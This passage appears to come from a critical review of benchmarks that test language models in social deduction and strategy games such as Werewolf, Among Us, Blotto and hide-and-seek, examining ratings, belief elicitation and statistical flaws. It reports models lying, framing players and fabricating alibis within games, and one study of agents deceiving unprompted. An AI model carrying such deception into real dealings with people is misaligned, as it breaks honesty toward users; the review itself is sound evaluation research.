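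The organisers consider the rankings in Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma the easiest to interpret. That is reasonable for the top of the Blotto table, where the three best small agents never forfeited in 446 games. Further down, forfeits again distort the ranking. The fourth-placed small agent, Corleone, won about 73 of its 183 Blotto games, but 71 of those wins were forfeits, so it won only about two of the 112 games that were played to the end. Nearly all the forfeits seem to have come from a single opponent, which forfeited 77 of its 79 games.

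The prisoner's dilemma has no recorded errors partly because the software replaces an unreadable reply with cooperation. An agent that can't follow the format therefore looks like one that trusts its opponent, and an opponent who defects against it collects 5 points.

### What the winning agents did

The strongest entry outside Secret Mafia was a small model, Qwen3-8B, which the In2AI team trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and is trained to repeat the choices that worked out. It came first in both divisions. In the unlimited division, its overall rating was 38.0, narrowly ahead of a GPT-5 agent with prompts written for each game, at 37.1. In2AI scored each action by its consequences and left out actions with no visible result, such as a valid Codenames clue whose guesser then sent an unreadable reply. The model trained against other models, at first GPT-OSS-120B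 with prompts that made it aggressive, cooperative or unpredictable, and later stronger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another team, STARS, took second place in the small-model division without any training. Its agent wrote and ran short programs to work out legal troop splits, track who had cooperated, and discard dangerous Codenames clues. In Blotto, one team used no language model during play. Its network of about 6.8 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the 8-billion-parameter entries, learned partly from language models' suggestions and won 78.4% of 1,000 test games. These designs produce good moves without needing to represent what an opponent wants.

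Secret Mafia entries in the unlimited division relied more on explicit notes about the other players. The winner, Revac_8, ran on GPT-5 mini. One call to the model reviewed the evidence and estimated each player's role, and another used that review to write a message or cast a vote. The agent also kept a record of who had accused, defended or voted against whom. Another step chose a tone, such as aggressive to press a suspect or withdrawn after a failed lie.

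Notes did not help every model. The team that won the small-model division tested its agent in stages, starting with an untrained Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.7% |
| With a better prompt | 25.0% |
| With memory and written guesses about each role | 16.7% |
| With training on games by GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0% |

The memory layer prompted the model to summarise new statements and write one line on each player's likely role. With it, the win rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7%, which *MINDGAMES* attributes to the untrained model relying on its own poor summaries. All four percentages are consistent with 60 games per version. If each version did play 60 games, the fall is a difference of five wins and could easily be luck, but the later rise to 45.0% is too large for that. The fall is more credible because the runner-up's agent also did worse when the model had to decide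 what to remember.

Most agents in the competition, including the one built on GPT-5 nano, did better as mafia than in their other roles. Another team reported that splitting its GPT-5 mini agent into an assessor and a decision-maker raised its village win rate from 8.3% to 75.0% and its mafia win rate from 25.0% to 62.5%. These figures fit 20 games for each version, 12 as a villager and eight as mafia. If so, village wins rose from one to nine. That is still a real improvement, but with nine wins in 12 games, the true village win rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. Since an agent usually knows less as a villager, a better village record could come from keeping track of votes and claims as well as from reading people better.

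The organisers have since released a fixed set of the best small agents from 2025 for others to play against. A new agent plays 198 games on a schedule that balances seats and opponents, and only its own rating changes, so nobody can gain by choosing weak opponents. The results include a count of who made which errors. With 96 games of Secret Mafia, the margin of error on a win rate is still about 10 percentage points either way. A leading model of late 2026 might also beat these opponents so easily that the results wouldn't distinguish it from its rivals.

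### Foaster's Werewolf ranking

Foaster tested larger models in six-player Werewolf. In its version, a Witch can save one player and kill one, and a mayor, elected by the players at the start, breaks ties. The election gives players something to judge on the first day. Each of the seven models played ten matches against every other model, 210 matches in all, and received separate Elo ratings as werewolf and as villager.

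GPT-5 came first with an overall rating of 1,492 and won 96.7% of its games, according to The Decoder. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second at 1,261 and won 63.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (1,188), Qwen3-235B (1,176), GPT-5 mini (1,173) and Kimi-K2 (1,130) followed with similar ratings, and GPT-OSS-120B came last at 980 with 15% of its games won.

GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, a win rate with a 95% interval from 89% to 99%, so its lead is not luck. Its Elo rating of 1,492 understates that lead, because by the Elo formula a player with that rating should win only about 87% of its games against these six opponents. A Bradley–Terry fit would have matched the actual number of wins, so the Elo ratings had probably not settled. The order of the four models in the middle means little, because a gap of 58 points corresponds to a win rate of only 58%.

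Foaster also measured how often each model's werewolves manipulated the village. GPT-5's rate was 93% on both the first and second day, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi-K2's from 53% to 30%. Foaster attributes the declines to the growing amount of information, which makes lies harder to sustain. But some games end or lose a werewolf before the second day, so the two days cover different sets of games, and this alone could change the rates.

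The transcripts contain better evidence of players reasoning about each other. In one game, Kimi-K2, playing the werewolf Hugo, wondered aloud why the wolves had chosen to target Alice. Alice asked how Hugo could know this, since nobody had announced the target and only the werewolves and the Witch knew it. Hugo then claimed to be the Witch, reasoning privately that the real Witch might not dare to contradict him.

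Other wins depended more on how the losing side played. In a match that Foaster added later, Grok 4 was the Seer and announced on the first day that the mayor was a werewolf. The mayor, Grok 4 Fast, called the accusation hasty and divisive, and the village voted out the Seer. A high werewolf rating therefore partly reflects how easily the other models give in to pressure.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in 2025 with chess. Its public events are knockout tournaments with commentary, in which most models play only a few matches. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the chess ranking is instead based on over a hundred matches between every pair of models. A hundred games between two equal players still leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way in the win rate, but the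 ranking also counts each model's hundred games against every other opponent.

In February 2026, Google added Werewolf and heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (two-player poker with no cap on bets) to Game Arena. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which led the Werewolf standings in January 2026, also led in chess, where players have no hidden information and nobody to persuade. General reasoning ability may therefore account for much of their success in Werewolf. Kelly's evidence for a more specific skill is that the models noticed when a player's votes did not match that player's public claims, and used this to win over teammates.

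Poker needs a different approach because the results depend so much on the cards. Evaluators can deal the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped, so that each model gets both the good hands and the bad ones. They can also subtract an estimate of luck from each result, which reduces the number of hands they need. Neither step shows whether a model won by learning its opponent's habits or by following a general strategy that works against everybody.

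### Navigation failures in SocialGrid

In Among Us, players have to move around to observe each other, so a model that gets stuck behind a door will see very little. Shindo and colleagues tested how much this matters, using open-weight models with 14 billion to 120 billion parameters. They first removed the impostors and asked seven crewmates to walk to their tasks and do them. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model, completed only half of the tasks. Other models walked back and forth between the same squares or repeatedly opened and closed a door.

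The benchmark therefore includes an optional Planning Oracle, which calculates a route and suggests the next action. GPT-OSS-120B finished every task with this help, while the other models improved but did not finish them all.

In the main tournament, one model controlled five crewmates, another controlled two impostors, and all seven players had the aid. Impostors won about 93% of the games. On the smaller map, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest win rate as the crew, at 19.4%, while Gemma3-27B won 1.1% of its games. But crews can win by finishing their tasks and often ran out of time, so the crew ratings probably reflect largely how well the models navigate the map. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that settings such as how often impostors may kill could also explain the imbalance.

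The voting results are more relevant to social skill. Two of the other six players are impostors at the start, so a random vote would pick an impostor a third of the time. The models' votes picked one 29.9% of the time on average, and no model did clearly better than chance. Giving the crew more or fewer rooms to cover made little difference.

Crewmates also rated their trust in each player from 0 to 1. Shindo and colleagues scored these ratings by their mean squared distance from the truth, where lower is better. Most models scored near 0.33, which is what a player would get by choosing random numbers. A player who ignored all the evidence and gave everyone a one-in-three chance of being an impostor would score about 0.22.

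These results do not yet establish that the models can't read other players. SocialGrid deliberately leaves out discussion so that persuasive speech can't make up for poor observation. This leaves a crewmate who witnesses nothing with little to go on. In about 16% of 64,184 votes, the model's stated reason was that it had no evidence. Votes based on weak signs such as erratic movement identified an impostor 43.9% of the time, which is better than chance. Such votes made up 63% of the total, so their accuracy is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 29.9%, unless that average gives equal weight to matchups with very different numbers of votes.

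Much stronger models now exist. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes models of late 2026 uncovering each other's conspiracies in Blood on the Clocktower, a game where players can talk.

### Can one number rank social skill?

A single rating implies that a better player does better against every opponent. Suppose instead that model A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. In a tournament with one of each, all three win half their games. If three more copies of B enter, A's win rate rises to 74% and C's falls to 26%, although no model plays differently. *Reevaluating openended evaluation of large language models* (2025) raises the related concern that models built to maximise Elo may specialise in a few skills at the expense of others.

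That work proposes equilibrium ratings, and Kaggle's Werewolf table also ranks models by an "Equilibrium Rating". The general idea is to find the mix of models a player would choose if everyone could choose freely, and to score each model against that mix. In the example, the mix is a third each of A, B and C, and all three models score 50% however many copies of B there are. This removes the distortion from a lopsided field of opponents, but the result is still a single number for winning.

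Shoresh and colleagues tested whether one number is enough to rate a player. Eight models, from Mistral Small 3 24B to GPT-5, played 928 matches of five games that mix cooperation and competition. In one game, players divide the proceeds of a coalition, and in another they try to share a fishery without exhausting it. In each round, the players exchanged messages in pairs, privately predicted each other's moves, and then acted.

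GPT-5 had the highest overall Elo rating, 1,603, and Mistral the lowest, 1,420, but Mistral still outscored GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. Shoresh and colleagues tested how well the ratings predicted who would outscore whom, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One rating per model scored 0.67. Adjusting each model's rating for each game raised this only to 0.69, and describing each model by up to seven hidden skills raised it to at most 0.70. A single rating therefore predicted results almost as well as any fixed differences between the models could, but the predictions were only modestly accurate.

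An overall rating also hides some large differences between games. GPT-5 ranked first in four of the five games but only fourth in Scheduler, where players with conflicting preferences must agree on one option. The MindGames results vary even more. One 8-billion-parameter agent from the RLGaming team ranked first in its division at Codenames but won only 1.9% of its 257 prisoner's dilemma games.

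Shoresh and colleagues then tried to predict results from what players did in each match. They measured how accurately a player predicted others, how predictable it was, what share of the available resources it claimed, and how much its messages influenced the others. A second language model judged influence, planning and learning from the transcripts. Predictions based on these measures scored 0.75 for models left out of the fitting, and 0.82 when the weights could differ between games.

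Influence and predictability had the largest weights, and accurate prediction of other players had one of the smallest. This ranking is tentative. When another model repeated the judging, it gave exactly the same mark, on a scale from 0 to 3, in only 54% of cases. The judge also read the players' reasoning and decisions from the same match, so a high mark for influence may partly describe success that had already happened.

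Being predictable may help in games like these, because others can coordinate only with a player whose next move they can guess. In Secret Mafia or poker, predictability would usually be a weakness. Behaviour that raises a model's rating in one kind of game may therefore lower it in another, and a model could rank highly in these five games without being especially good at predicting its opponents.

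## Asking players what they believe during a game

Besides judging players by their results, an evaluator can pause the game and ask a player for the probability that, for example, player 3 is an impostor. This is called belief elicitation. The evaluator can then score the answer against the true roles, whatever happens in the rest of the game.

Mirakhor (2026) used this method in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* to find out whether models that win as impostors do so by deceiving other players. In the study, 21 models played 8,718 games of AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us.

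### When to ask and what to ask

If the evaluator asks only once, just before the vote, the answer reflects both what the player saw and what the others said. Mirakhor therefore asked twice in each meeting, once before anyone spoke and again after the last speech but before the vote. If a crewmate puts the chance that Red is an impostor at 25% before the discussion and 60% after it, the discussion probably caused most of the change. Some of it could be noise, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next. The two answers also don't show which speeches contributed to the change. Asking after every statement would show that, but it takes many more calls to the model and interrupts the game more.

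At each point, the player gives a separate probability that each of the others is an impostor. These need not add up to 100%, since there may be two impostors. The player also states how likely it is to vote for each living player or to skip the vote, since a crewmate may suspect Red most and still plan to vote for someone else. The questions would differ in other games. In hide-and-seek, for example, the evaluator would ask where an opponent is.

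A model can answer in two ways. It can write down a number, the stated probability, which shows what the player is willing to say. An impostor may answer in character and claim to suspect someone else. Alternatively, the evaluator can ask "Is player 3 the Impostor?" and read off how much probability the model gives to "Yes" and to "No" as its next word. The token probability is then

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

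If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.50, the result is 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. Mirakhor could calculate this only for the 11 open-weight models, because the companies behind the other ten don't release these probabilities.

AmongUs-X gives little support for treating the token probability as what the model really believes. Across 78,838 pairs of answers from self-play, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.34, and the token probabilities were further from the true frequencies. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since "the Impostor" makes little sense in a game with two Impostors.

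### Scoring the answers

Suppose a crewmate faces four other players, one of whom is an impostor. With no evidence, the crewmate can only give each a 25% chance of being the impostor. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between these probabilities and the truth, here (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4, or about 0.19. A crewmate who gives 70% to the real impostor and 10% to each of the others scores 0.03. One who gives 70% to an innocent player and 10% to each of the others scores 0.33, which is worse than giving all four players equal probabilities.

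If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the players it rates as 70% likely to be impostors are impostors. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups the answers into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between each bin's average answer and its actual share of impostors, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose half of a model's answers are 20% and half are 70%, and the actual shares of impostors in those two groups are 20% and 50%. The gaps are 0 and 0.20, so the error is 0.10.

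If a quarter of the other players are impostors, a crewmate who gives each of them a 25% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but has detected nothing. An evaluator therefore has to compare a player's Brier score with the score the player could get by knowing only the number of impostors.

### The eight measures in AmongUs-X

Each AmongUs-X game has five to seven players, one or two of them impostors, on a map with 14 rooms. The impostors win by killing enough of the crew or by lasting until time runs out. Mirakhor calculates eight measures from the players' answers and the simulator's records.

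| Measure | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | Brier score of a player's suspicions against the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | Fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over a meeting |
| Social influence | Change in the other players' voting intentions over a meeting |
| Belief volatility | Change in one player's own suspicions over a meeting |
| Intra-faction consensus | How far one side's intended votes concentrate on one target |
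| Alibi grounding | Overlap between the rooms a player claims to have visited and those it did visit |
| Zero-shot coordination | How widely a side spreads over the map, combined with how far its members' claimed locations overlap |
| Objective viability | Progress with tasks or killings, combined with how long the player survives |

For detection, let *b*ᵢ(*j*) be the probability player *i* gives that player *j* is an impostor, and let *y*ⱼ be 1 if that is true and 0 if not. In a game with *n* players,

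*C*ᵢ = [1/(*n* − 1)] · Σ (*b*ᵢ(*j*) − *y*ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all the other players. Mirakhor reports 1 − *C*, so that higher is better.

Deceptive efficacy is the mean fall in suspicion of impostor *i* among the crewmates *O* who answered both times:

Δ*S*ᵢ = (1/|*O*|) · Σ (*b*ⱼ(*i*) before − *b*ⱼ(*i*) after), summed over every crewmate *j* in *O*.

Suppose four crewmates put the chance that Red is an impostor at 0.25, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30 before a meeting, and at 0.35, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.45 after it. Red's efficacy is the average fall in these estimates. The four falls are −0.10, 0.05, −0.20 and −0.15, so Red's efficacy is −0.10. One crewmate became less suspicious of Red, but average suspicion rose by 10 percentage points.

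Some of the other measures are less informative than they sound. Social influence credits each speaker with the whole change in the other players' votes, so in a given meeting, a player who said nothing useful gets nearly the same score as the player who persuaded the others. An impostor's objective viability is the harmonic mean (an average that stays low if either number is low) of the share of the crew it killed and the share of the game it survived, so it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

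### Do ratings track detection and deception?

In the cross-play games, one model played the crew and another the impostors. Twenty models took part, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, and each received separate ratings for the two roles. Crew ratings correlated strongly with detection (0.81) and with how far the crew agreed on a target (0.83). Impostor ratings correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22) and more strongly with objective viability (0.47).

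Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins can't measure deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso proposed one such rating, "Deception Elo", in *Among Us* (2025). The criticism is sound in principle, because an impostor who kills quickly and hides until time runs out wins without persuading anybody.

The correlations themselves are less secure. The figure of 0.81 uses raw win rates, but the models faced different opponents, with only 74 of the 380 possible pairings taking place. With Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill ratings from the same games, the correlation between crew rating and detection falls to 0.44 or 0.48. For impostors, the sample of 20 models is so small that a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.60, which includes the 0.47 for viability. Within each of the four game set-ups, the two correlations were similar. Viability also has a built-in advantage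 because it counts killings, which win the game for impostors.

In self-play, impostors' win rates correlated with their deceptive efficacy at 0.65, although Mirakhor describes the relationship as flat. The crews were copies of the same models as the impostors, so crews that were poor at detecting deception may explain both the higher win rates and the higher efficacy. AmongUs-X therefore shows that a win is poor evidence of deception, without establishing that deception is useless for winning.

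### Is detection solved?

Mirakhor writes that in self-play "detection is solved but deception is not". The crew won 93.5% and 92.3% of games with one impostor, but 45.6% and 65.2% with two. Average detection scores fell from 0.87 to 0.75 and from 0.88 to 0.78. Mirakhor considers this drop modest and attributes the crews' losses to impostors covering for each other.

Comparing the scores with those of a player who knows only the number of impostors changes how to interpret them. With two impostors among five other players, such a player would give each a 40% chance of being an impostor and score 1 − 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.76.

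The comparison depends on whether the measure includes dead players. The formula covers all the other players, so a crewmate gets easy credit for knowing that a murdered player was innocent. But Mirakhor describes the calibration data as covering only living players. The table therefore gives the counting player's score at the start of the game and two scores after one killing, one that counts the dead player as a correct answer and one that leaves the dead player out.

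| Set-up | Models' detection score | Counting, nobody dead | Counting, one dead and included | Counting, one dead and left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crew, 1 impostor | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 5 crew, 1 impostor | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 4 crew, 2 impostors | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 5 crew, 2 impostors | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Impostors' own answers could also distort the comparison, because impostors know the roles and could score perfectly. Mirakhor lists detection under the crewmates' results, so the scores probably exclude those answers. However, the reported share of impostors in the smallest set-up is 23%, although at least a quarter of the living players a crewmate could suspect must be impostors. Dead players, impostors' answers or missing replies must have affected this figure. With the reported shares in place of the theoretical ones, a counting player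 would score 0.82, 0.84, 0.77 and 0.78, which hardly changes the comparison.

With one impostor, the models clearly did better than counting. With two, they did about as well as a player who had seen and heard nothing. Crews may therefore have lost these games because they couldn't tell who the impostors were, although the rules also make two impostors harder to beat. These averages include small models such as Llama 3.2 3B, which scored lowest over all four set-ups, at 0.76. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.86, compared with about 0.80 for counting. The strongest models may well have beaten counting even with two impostors.

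### How far to trust the stated numbers

Mirakhor reports that crewmates' stated probabilities in cross-play were almost perfectly calibrated, with errors between 0.005 and 0.018 for each model. But only about 2% to 6% of the answers used to calculate these errors concerned an actual impostor. With one or two impostors among four to six other players, the share should be around 20% to 40%. When 2% of the answers concern an impostor, a model that always answered 0% would have an error of only 0.02.

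The number of answers is also odd. Cross-play produced about 620 per game and the open-weight models' self-play about 60, but the number about actual impostors was similar, at roughly 15 and 17 per game. Nearly all the extra answers must therefore be about players, or entries in the data, that weren't impostors. This problem doesn't seem to affect the detection scores used for the correlations, because they range from 0.76 to 0.88, which is plausible for normal games.

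The self-play figures are more believable and show much larger errors, 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for token probabilities. Sample size can't be the main reason, though Mirakhor attributes the larger errors to smaller samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave 9,376 answers in self-play and had an error of 0.18, while GPT-5.4 Mini gave 3,476 and had an error of 0.02. Some models are much better calibrated than others, so an evaluator should check calibration before comparing one model's "70%" with another's.

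### Why talking made impostors look worse

In self-play, every model had negative deceptive efficacy. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest value, at −0.167, and GPT-5.4 was near the top at −0.020. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the highest, at −0.005, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. Mirakhor takes the results to mean that impostors won without deceiving anyone.

The measure can't support such a strong conclusion, because everyone speaks between the two questions. If a crewmate reports seeing Red near the body, suspicion of Red will rise no matter how well Red lies. A skilful impostor might limit the rise to 5 points when it would have been 20 if they had stayed silent, and would still have negative efficacy.

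Suspicion of an impostor should rise somewhat on average whenever a discussion contains any information and the listeners use it sensibly. Suppose a crewmate starts out 25% sure that a player is an impostor, then listens for a clue that turns up 60% of the time when the player is guilty and 40% when the player is innocent. Hearing the clue raises suspicion to 33%, and not hearing it lowers suspicion to 18%. If the player really is an impostor, average suspicion after the discussion is 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 18%, or about 27%, so efficacy is slightly negative even though nobody has made a mistake.

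The self-play results fit this explanation. Models with better detection scores had worse deceptive efficacy, with a correlation of −0.75. Since copies of the same model played the crew, the efficacy score may largely reflect how well the crewmates detected impostors. A fairer test would rerun the same meeting with the impostor's speeches removed or replaced by neutral ones, and ask the crewmates again what they believe. The difference between their answers in the two versions would be the effect of what the impostor said.

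The harness also helps the impostor lie. After a killing, it chooses a room for the impostor to claim as an alibi. Before each meeting, it offers a menu of three lies: a safe alibi, a plan to frame a crewmate, and a false story about when the victim was last alive. A filter then rejects statements in which impostors confess or mention the scene of the crime, along with claims about rooms the speaker couldn't have seen, and the model has to try again. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a false alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. Mirakhor introduced these aids so that clumsy confessions wouldn't decide the games. As a result, AmongUs-X tests how well a model delivers a lie from a menu, but gives little evidence of whether it would think of one itself.

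The harness also helps listeners by checking claims such as "I was in Admin" against its records of where players were. It can then add the label "LIE DETECTED" or "CONFIRMED" to a listener's prompt. The harness may therefore give an impostor a false alibi and then label that alibi a lie in the crew's prompts. If so, part of the rise in suspicion comes from the label and would happen however convincing the impostor was. Playing the same games without the labels would show how large that part is.

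### Vague answers and outright lies

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) examines how often impostors lie when they aren't given lies to tell. It uses 1,100 games of a text-based Among Us, played by groups of four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. Another model, Gemini, sorted what the players said into falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving something out) and equivocation (being vague in a misleading way).

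Equivocation made up 91.2% of the statements classed as deceptive, and falsification 2.2%. In a typical equivocation, a player admits having been near Storage but claims not to have seen much. None of the three forms of deception reliably predicted whether the impostors won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

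These results are not enough to conclude that the agents prefer vagueness to lying. Gemini classed about 98% of all statements as attempts to get others to do something, such as suggesting a room to check. It classed only 1.7% of the impostors' statements as factual claims, so the impostors had few chances to lie. Equivocation was also the most common label for both roles, so Llama 3.2 may talk this way in general.

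The labels are uncertain too. Milkowski and Weninger compared Gemini's labels with people's on 50 statements and found 86% agreement. But if about 2% of statements are lies, a sample of 50 contains about one, so the check barely tests how well Gemini spots lies. Concealment is even harder to label, because the labeller has to know what the speaker left out. Since nobody asked the crewmates what they believed, the study also can't show whether a vague answer made anyone less suspicious.

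### Labelling every statement

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure lying and lie detection separately by asking players about every public statement in eight-player Werewolf. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it was an omission, a distortion, a misdirection or a fabrication. Every other player judged whether the statement was deceptive and rated their own suspicion from 0 to 1. The harness then updated each player's running suspicion of the speaker, giving the new rating a weight of 0.7 and the previous value a weight of 0.3. For example, a new rating of 0.80 would raise a player's suspicion from 0.40 to 0.68.

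Agarwal and colleagues don't name the model used in the 100 games. The werewolves won 70 games, the village won 10, and 20 had no winner. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models lie often but detect lies only moderately well. When a listener called a statement deceptive, the speaker agreed about 72% of the time.

Speakers called their own statements deceptive 69% of the time, so a listener who picked statements at random would have done nearly as well. Overall, listeners' judgements matched the speakers' labels 52% of the time, whereas calling every statement deceptive would have matched 69% of the time. The suspicion ratings had Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29 against the speakers' labels, which is worse than the 0.25 a listener would have scored by always saying 50%.

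The speakers' labels are the main problem. Villagers, who have no secret role to protect, called 71% of their statements deceptive, compared with 76% for Werewolves. Agarwal and colleagues give 31% for Werewolves in their summary, which doesn't match these counts. If innocent players count ordinary caution as deception, the labels can't show who is lying. Asking speakers to choose from a list of deceptions may also encourage them to report deception, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts may shape behaviour.

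Listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions, 40.1% of fabrications and 51.4% of truthful statements. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that listeners miss omissions but catch fabrications.

More encouragingly, average suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of Villagers stayed near 45%. This comparison uses players' true roles, so it doesn't depend on how honest players thought they were being. But it may overstate how much the villagers worked out, because in a separate breakdown of end-of-game suspicion, Villagers rated Werewolves at 46% and the Seer, who was on their side, at 54%.

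### Does asking change the game?

A player that has to state its suspicions may consider them when it otherwise wouldn't. If its answer stays in its prompt, the player may also stick to what it said. A direct way to test for these effects is to play the same games with and without the questions and compare the moves.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, examined the related concern that agents seem to plan deception because the evaluation prompts them to. They ran a resource-gathering simulation with GPT-5.4, using prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. Among agents with the same goals, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents. This shows that agents can deceive without a prompt that mentions deception. But because the measure found more deception among allies than among rivals, it may be measuring something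 other than attempts to gain an advantage.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that belief prompts can alter play. The researchers ran 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf with one model, deepseek-chat. They had a program calculate each player's suspicions from claims, votes and deaths and put the results in the prompt, rather than asking players for their beliefs.

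The program works with odds. Three of the nine players are werewolves, so a villager starts with a 3/8 probability that any other player is a werewolf, or odds of 3 to 5. An accusation from a credible player might double the odds to 6 to 5, a probability of about 55%. The same accusation from a player already under suspicion would raise the odds by less. Gao and colleagues set these weights by hand, so the probabilities are only rough estimates.

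In 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds, the good side won 20.5% of games without the suspicions and 39.0% with them. It won only the game with the suspicions in 58 pairs and only the game without them in 21, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The Witch also mistakenly poisoned a player on her own side in 22 games without the suspicions, compared with four with them.

The obvious explanation is that the good players used the information to find the werewolves, but other results count against it:

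| Who saw the suspicions | Games | Good side's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% |

The difference between 25.3% and 31.3% could be chance. It is harder to explain why the good side benefits at all when only the werewolves see the suspicions. Perhaps the extra text makes werewolves play worse, for instance by drawing their attention to teammates they already know about.

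Players also seldom followed the program's advice, choosing its top suspect only 21% of the time. That figure understates how often the good side followed it, because werewolves have good reason not to vote for one another. When only the good side saw the suspicions, its choices matched the top suspect 37% of the time. In those games, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 38% for a random pick at the start, so ignoring the advice was often reasonable. Telling players more firmly to follow it raised agreement only from 25% to 28% and didn't improve the good side's results.

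Gao and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they suggest two comparisons. One would shuffle the suspicions among the players, so that the prompt looked the same but the information was useless. If the good side still won more often, the information could not be the reason. The other would use a prompt written without any section on beliefs. In this study, the players who saw no suspicions still had the rest of the belief-oriented prompt, which may have made them play worse than they would have with an ordinary one.

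## Testing predictions against opponents with known rules

In a hidden-role game, the evaluator knows who the werewolves are and can score a player's guesses about them. But if another language model plays the werewolf, nobody knows what that model predicts the villagers will do, or how likely it was to make a particular move. Some researchers therefore replace the opponent with a program that calculates both before every move. They can then compare the tested model's forecasts with the program's calculations.

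Scoring forecasts against the program's known probabilities also makes the scores less noisy. Suppose the program has an 80% chance of hiding in the attic and a model forecasts exactly 80%. If the program hides in the cellar, the Brier score for that round is a poor 0.64, even though the forecast matched the true probability. If the forecast is compared with that probability instead, the error is zero wherever the program hides.

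### Opponents that reason to a known depth

The programs differ in how many steps of "she thinks that I think" reasoning they carry out. A depth-0 opponent learns which choice the other player tends to make and responds to that habit. A depth-1 opponent assumes that the other player is at depth 0 and is learning *its* habits. A depth-2 opponent allows for the possibility that the other player is reasoning at depth 1.

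Suppose a model is looking for an opponent who hides in either the attic or the cellar. So far the model has mostly looked in the attic, and the opponent has mostly hidden in the cellar.

| Opponent's depth | What it expects the seeker to do | Where it hides | Where the seeker should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look in the attic again, out of habit | Cellar | Cellar |
| 1 | Look in the cellar, where the opponent usually hides | Attic | Attic |
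| 2 | Look in the cellar, expecting the opponent to avoid the attic | Attic | Attic |

The real programs are less rigid. They hold their expectations as probabilities, revise them after every round, and sometimes pick the less promising place.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, used this game to study the chain from the history of play to a forecast, then to the best reply, and then to the payoff. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise. The hider's points are the reverse.

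If the hider is 80% likely to choose the attic, a seeker who looks there gains 0.6 points on average. A seeker who forecasts 55% makes the same choice as one who forecasts 80%, but a seeker who forecasts 45% looks in the cellar and loses 0.6 points on average. A model can therefore earn the full payoff with a poor forecast, as long as the forecast is above 50%.

### Live play in hide-and-seek

In each condition, models played 20 matches of 50 rounds. Their opponents were programs of depth 0, 1 and 2, plus three simpler ones, such as "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. A player who chose by coin toss would average zero against any of them, so a clearly negative score means the opponent is exploiting a pattern in the model's play.

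Several models scored worse against the depth-2 program than they would have by tossing a coin. Qwen2.5-72B averaged −13.0 points per match as seeker and −16.1 as hider, below the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B (−4.9 and −11.1). Opponents with simple habits were far easier to exploit. Gemma 4 31B, reasoning before each move, averaged 43.9 points as hider against an opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift. Against the depth-2 program it averaged −1.8, which is too close to zero to distinguish from coin-tossing.

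Xie and colleagues also prompted models to state the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before making their final choice. Against depth 2, this raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its 1.7-point gain as seeker could be chance. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the same kind of prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider.

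A separate run with Qwen2.5-7B shows one way such a prompt can fail. A seeker should choose the place it predicts. The model always took the "best action" it had written down, but that action matched its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds, an example of the knowing-doing gap described earlier.

Further training on past matches labelled with the best move helped Qwen2.5-7B avoid losing to the depth-2 opponent. Its average score rose by about 16 points as seeker, to 2.3, and by about 13 points as hider, to −1.2. Both new scores are close to what choosing moves by coin flip would earn, so the model may have become harder to predict without becoming much better at predicting.

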